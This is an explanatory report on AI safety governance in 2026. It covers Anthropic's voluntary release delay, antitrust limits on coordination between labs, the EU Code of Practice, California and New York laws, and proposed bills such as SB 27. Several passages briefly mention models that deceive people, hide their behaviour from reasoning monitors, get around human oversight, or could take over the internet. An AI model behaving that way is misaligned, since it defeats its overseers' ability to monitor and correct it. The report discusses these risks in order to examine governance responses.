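Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had listed on the Nasdaq 11 days earlier, and its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

A single day's price is weak evidence about why investors bought the shares. Newly listed shares often move sharply, and unconfirmed rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. Some experts dismissed the claims as probably overblown (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors might have believed the rumours anyway, or taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had an unusually powerful model. They might also have thought that stricter safety would reduce the chance of an expensive disaster.

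The rise shows that a company can announce a delay of at least six weeks without an immediate collapse in its share price. Investors might still reject a year's delay, and Anthropic might lose customers if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree to wait

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so slowing down may also have had practical advantages. Altman later said he hoped the field would agree on common limits on prediction error (quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase).

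Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose were safety. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development.

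Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a method for detecting rogue agents seems much safer legally than agreeing on a release date. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help companies share safety research, but it would probably reassure them less about a joint delay.

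A law like the one Amodei wants would reduce this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a bargain with its rivals. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing the companies of using regulation to protect themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable for testing and evaluators, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly restrict companies that already had the most powerful models.

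In an open letter on 28 July called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would matter even to people who oppose an immediate slowdown, because governments cannot enforce a limit later without a way to measure compliance.

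The letter may also have put some pressure on companies through recruitment. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he considers this part of the "race to the top". Mowshowitz mostly likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Companies might then copy the practices that are best for recruitment rather than those that reduce risk most.

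### Critics who wanted a much longer delay

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's best standard is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that staying ahead helps Anthropic influence other companies but also speeds up the field. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety, which is a bad bargain if the safety standard remains too low. He adds that Anthropic could still influence its rivals from second place.

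On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke there. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A 14-day wait would not satisfy these critics, because it only delays the use of AI to build more capable AI.

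Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that democratic countries must not let authoritarian ones build it first. He also argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could make much better use of extra time now.

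This argument makes the length of Anthropic's delays harder to defend. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A six-week delay is a useful start on that timescale, but gaining a year would take nearly nine of them.

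## Gates written into law

The usual answer to the objection from competition is a law that makes every developer wait, so that none loses customers by being careful. In the two-developer game, this works if the penalty for going ahead is more than half the value of winning, because each developer then does better by holding, whatever its rival does. But a law can have this effect only if it contains a gate, and most AI safety laws passed so far mainly require developers to publish documents and report accidents.

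| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Could it hold a model back? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | Yes, if the developer or the European Commission finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only indirectly, by making developers follow their own published rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in effect from January 2027 | Only indirectly, in the same way |
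| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed, voluntary | No |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December | Yes, by emergency order of the state |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December | Yes, from use in AI research |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The duties are binding, but the Act describes them only in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how to meet them, and developers can choose whether to sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

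The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the if-then commitment into a procedure.

1. The developer writes a framework that divides each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. It must be possible to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and at least one tier must lie beyond the current model.
2. It explains which safeguards each tier needs, and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.
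3. It runs quick tests during development and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The last step is a true gate that covers development and internal use as well as release. The law firm BCLP points out that the Code suggests staged access as one safeguard. The developer must also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before release.

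The developer has to leave a safety margin, like the buffer below a capability threshold. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the margin must allow for gaps in the tests and for people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 50 per cent on a test. If earlier tests underestimated models by 10 points, and the developer expects better tools to add another 8 after release, it should treat any model scoring above 32 per cent as having reached the tier. The Code does not give a figure for the margin.

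It also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that the developer must fix this level in advance, so it can't relax its standards just before a launch. This restriction is useful, but weak if the company can revise its framework a few months earlier. The AI Office receives each revision in full within five business days, with the reasons for it, so a company would at least have to defend a convenient change to a regulator.

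A developer can skip some of the work, including outside testing, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Unlike OpenAI's clause about rivals, this rule requires that the reference model itself have acceptable risks and that the developer know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. A company therefore cannot justify a dangerous release by pointing to a careless competitor. It will usually compare the new model with one of its own.

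### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the European Code and California's SB 53. It covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far smaller than those in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. Most risks have three tiers, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons the upper two closely match the older framework's High and Critical thresholds.

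European law made OpenAI address two further risks. One is harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which resembles the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped from its own framework. The other is loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the top tier for this risk if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from people who monitor its reasoning.

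These additions are less developed than the rest. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and its framework has no table of tiers for manipulation. The company thinks monitoring how people use a model addresses manipulation better than testing the model beforehand. This may be right, but it leaves one of the four risks without a specific threshold to check before release.

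If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It sets no numerical threshold for "too high" and judges each case on all the evidence together. The promise covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model has not changed much, if the model is about as safe as a reference model or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work, but until then the regulator may have an outdated report on the model the public is using.

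### What Europe has enforced so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two groups of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026,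 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission does not appear to have used any of these stronger powers by early December, and its capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36, or about one person for each company that received a request. Thorough tests of even one model can take weeks, so a unit of this size will have to rely heavily on the companies' own results.

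### Publishing rules in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

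SB 53 does not let California block a release. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the state senator who wrote the bill presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. But the law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework includes a promise not to deploy a model with too much remaining risk, so breaking that promise could also break California law. This makes a voluntary gate somewhat firmer, though a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

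SB 53 also discourages precise commitments, because a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a specific limit it has set but has little to fear if it promises only to use its judgement. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of the more important choices could be how much detail the state expects in a framework.

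New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. The RAISE Act would have set a gate, though a vague one, by prohibiting a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same basic approach in both laws and in a third from Illinois.

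The penalties are small for companies of this size. The table applies the maximum fines to a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million | 11 days |

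If this developer expected to gain $1 billion by releasing a model first, the game suggests that it would need to expect a penalty of more than $500 million to be deterred. The European maximum is barely enough, and only if the developer is almost certain that the Commission will catch it and impose the full amount. The American fines are far too small, though bad publicity and lawsuits could add to the penalty. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than its fines, because it removes the sales that made an early release attractive.

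### A bill to slow AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further by limiting how developers use their models and computers for research, whether or not they sell anything new. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, a week after Dario Amodei called for a legally required waiting period.

*Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), explains the bill's two main limits, which would begin on 1 April 2027. The team works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

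- The research cap would set a maximum share of a developer's computing power that it could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents.
- The deployment delay would prevent a developer from using a new model for that research until a fixed time after it last changed the model's weights. In the meantime it could train and test the model, use it for safety and security, and sell it to customers.

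Both would apply only to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill does not yet set the maximum share or the length of the delay.

SB 27's delay avoids one problem with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, which depends on what counts as a new model. Any change to the weights would restart the delay, so a company could not avoid it by calling a large advance an update. The bill also reverses the usual order of a staged release, since the public could use a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. That makes sense if the main danger is recursive self-improvement, but it does not protect the public from misuse.

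The cap would slow research immediately, but its effect could fade. Under a 40 per cent limit, a developer that uses 600,000 of its million chips for research would have to cut that number to 400,000. If its supply of chips doubles every year, 40 per cent of the total will reach 600,000 chips after about seven months. Lifland and colleagues expect the delay to matter more once AI systems do most of the research.

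From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of progress and require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computers. The maximum fine would be the greater of $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, per violation per day. Legislators have not yet chosen the percentage, but a daily fine based on revenue could be large enough to change a company's decision.

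A companion bill, AB 1, is closer to a conventional gate. It would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, and would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. The state could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

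Neither bill is law. California's attorney general sponsors both, but the legislative session begins in earnest only on 4 January 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Lawmakers would therefore have to work unusually fast for SB 27's limits to start in April as planned.

### Doubts about SB 27

Most of the early reactions that Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *RTFB* are favourable, including those of several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. One OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, likes AB 1 and some of SB 27 but worries about limiting research to a fraction of a company's computing power.

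If the law let developers use at most 40 per cent of their chips for research, a developer with a million chips could use 400,000, but one with half as many could use only 200,000, even if it had far fewer customers to serve. A company could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. The cap would therefore favour companies with large commercial businesses over those that mainly do research, although both might pose the same danger. A limit on the total amount of research computing would avoid this, but it would restrict the largest companies much more and would be harder to agree on.

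Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI is close enough to justify that risk. Someone who expects it to take much longer could accept his description of the bill and still reasonably oppose it.

Lifland and colleagues fear instead that the bill will do too little and come too late. They hope it could gain a year at best. One of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, only a month after the bill's limits would begin.

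They also consider enforcement too weak. Independent checks on developers' reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. At the recent rate, the length of task leading models can complete would double five times in that period. Until then, developers would measure their own computing power and choose how to measure it. They could also let start-ups do research with a new model during the delay, and later buy or copy the results.

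### Models and developers outside the law

All these laws use training computation to decide which models to cover, because it is easy to estimate before anyone tests a model. But better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model just below a law's threshold would match one that needs nine times as much computation today.

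The largest flaw that Lifland and colleagues find in SB 27 is that it would exempt models trained with less than 10^25 operations from both limits, so a company could use a new small model for research while the delay applied to its larger ones. They think methods are already improving fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that the company could legally use. Lowering this cutoff would reduce the problem but would also cover more developers whose models pose little risk. Legislators could instead base coverage partly on capability tests, but these could give the same ambiguous results that made Anthropic's thresholds difficult to use.

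These laws partly cover foreign developers. The European rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, and open-weight models that pose systemic risk are not exempt from the safety rules, as Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states. But the Commission cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A fine is also less of a threat to a developer with little business in Europe, and California has even less power over how a company in Beijing uses its chips.

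A strict American law could therefore reduce American developers' lead over Chinese ones. By Amodei's figures, a one-year delay could erase that lead if Chinese developers kept up the same pace. They might slow down too, since they have less computing power and learn from American models. Lifland and colleagues want to use the extra time partly to seek federal and international agreements, but they would need to reach them before the lead ran out.

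Writing gates into law changes the objection about competition but doesn't remove it. A law can keep a Californian company that delays a release from losing customers to a Californian rival that doesn't. But legislators must then decide whether to hold back their own companies while foreign ones continue, and the domestic companies have a strong reason to urge them not to.

### Washington and Beijing

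The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It reportedly calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

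The accord would help a shared gate if its evaluators could confirm that every company was keeping its promises. But none of its reported terms requires a company to delay a model, and the only hint of a stronger requirement is a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Moonshot, which published the weights of a model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, did not sign it.

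Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule for every American developer. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced and would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in its current form, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. The act could help or harm the case for waiting, depending on whether the federal framework included its own gate.

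The government has already shown that it can stop a model without a new law. In June, its export controls led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. But officials acted after the models were on sale, without a published threshold, and only against Anthropic, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. Such an order worsens the competitive disadvantage of a gate because it applies to one company and not its rivals.

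Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced a capability threshold or waiting period that binds developers in both countries. To reach one, the two governments would need a way to check each other's internal models.
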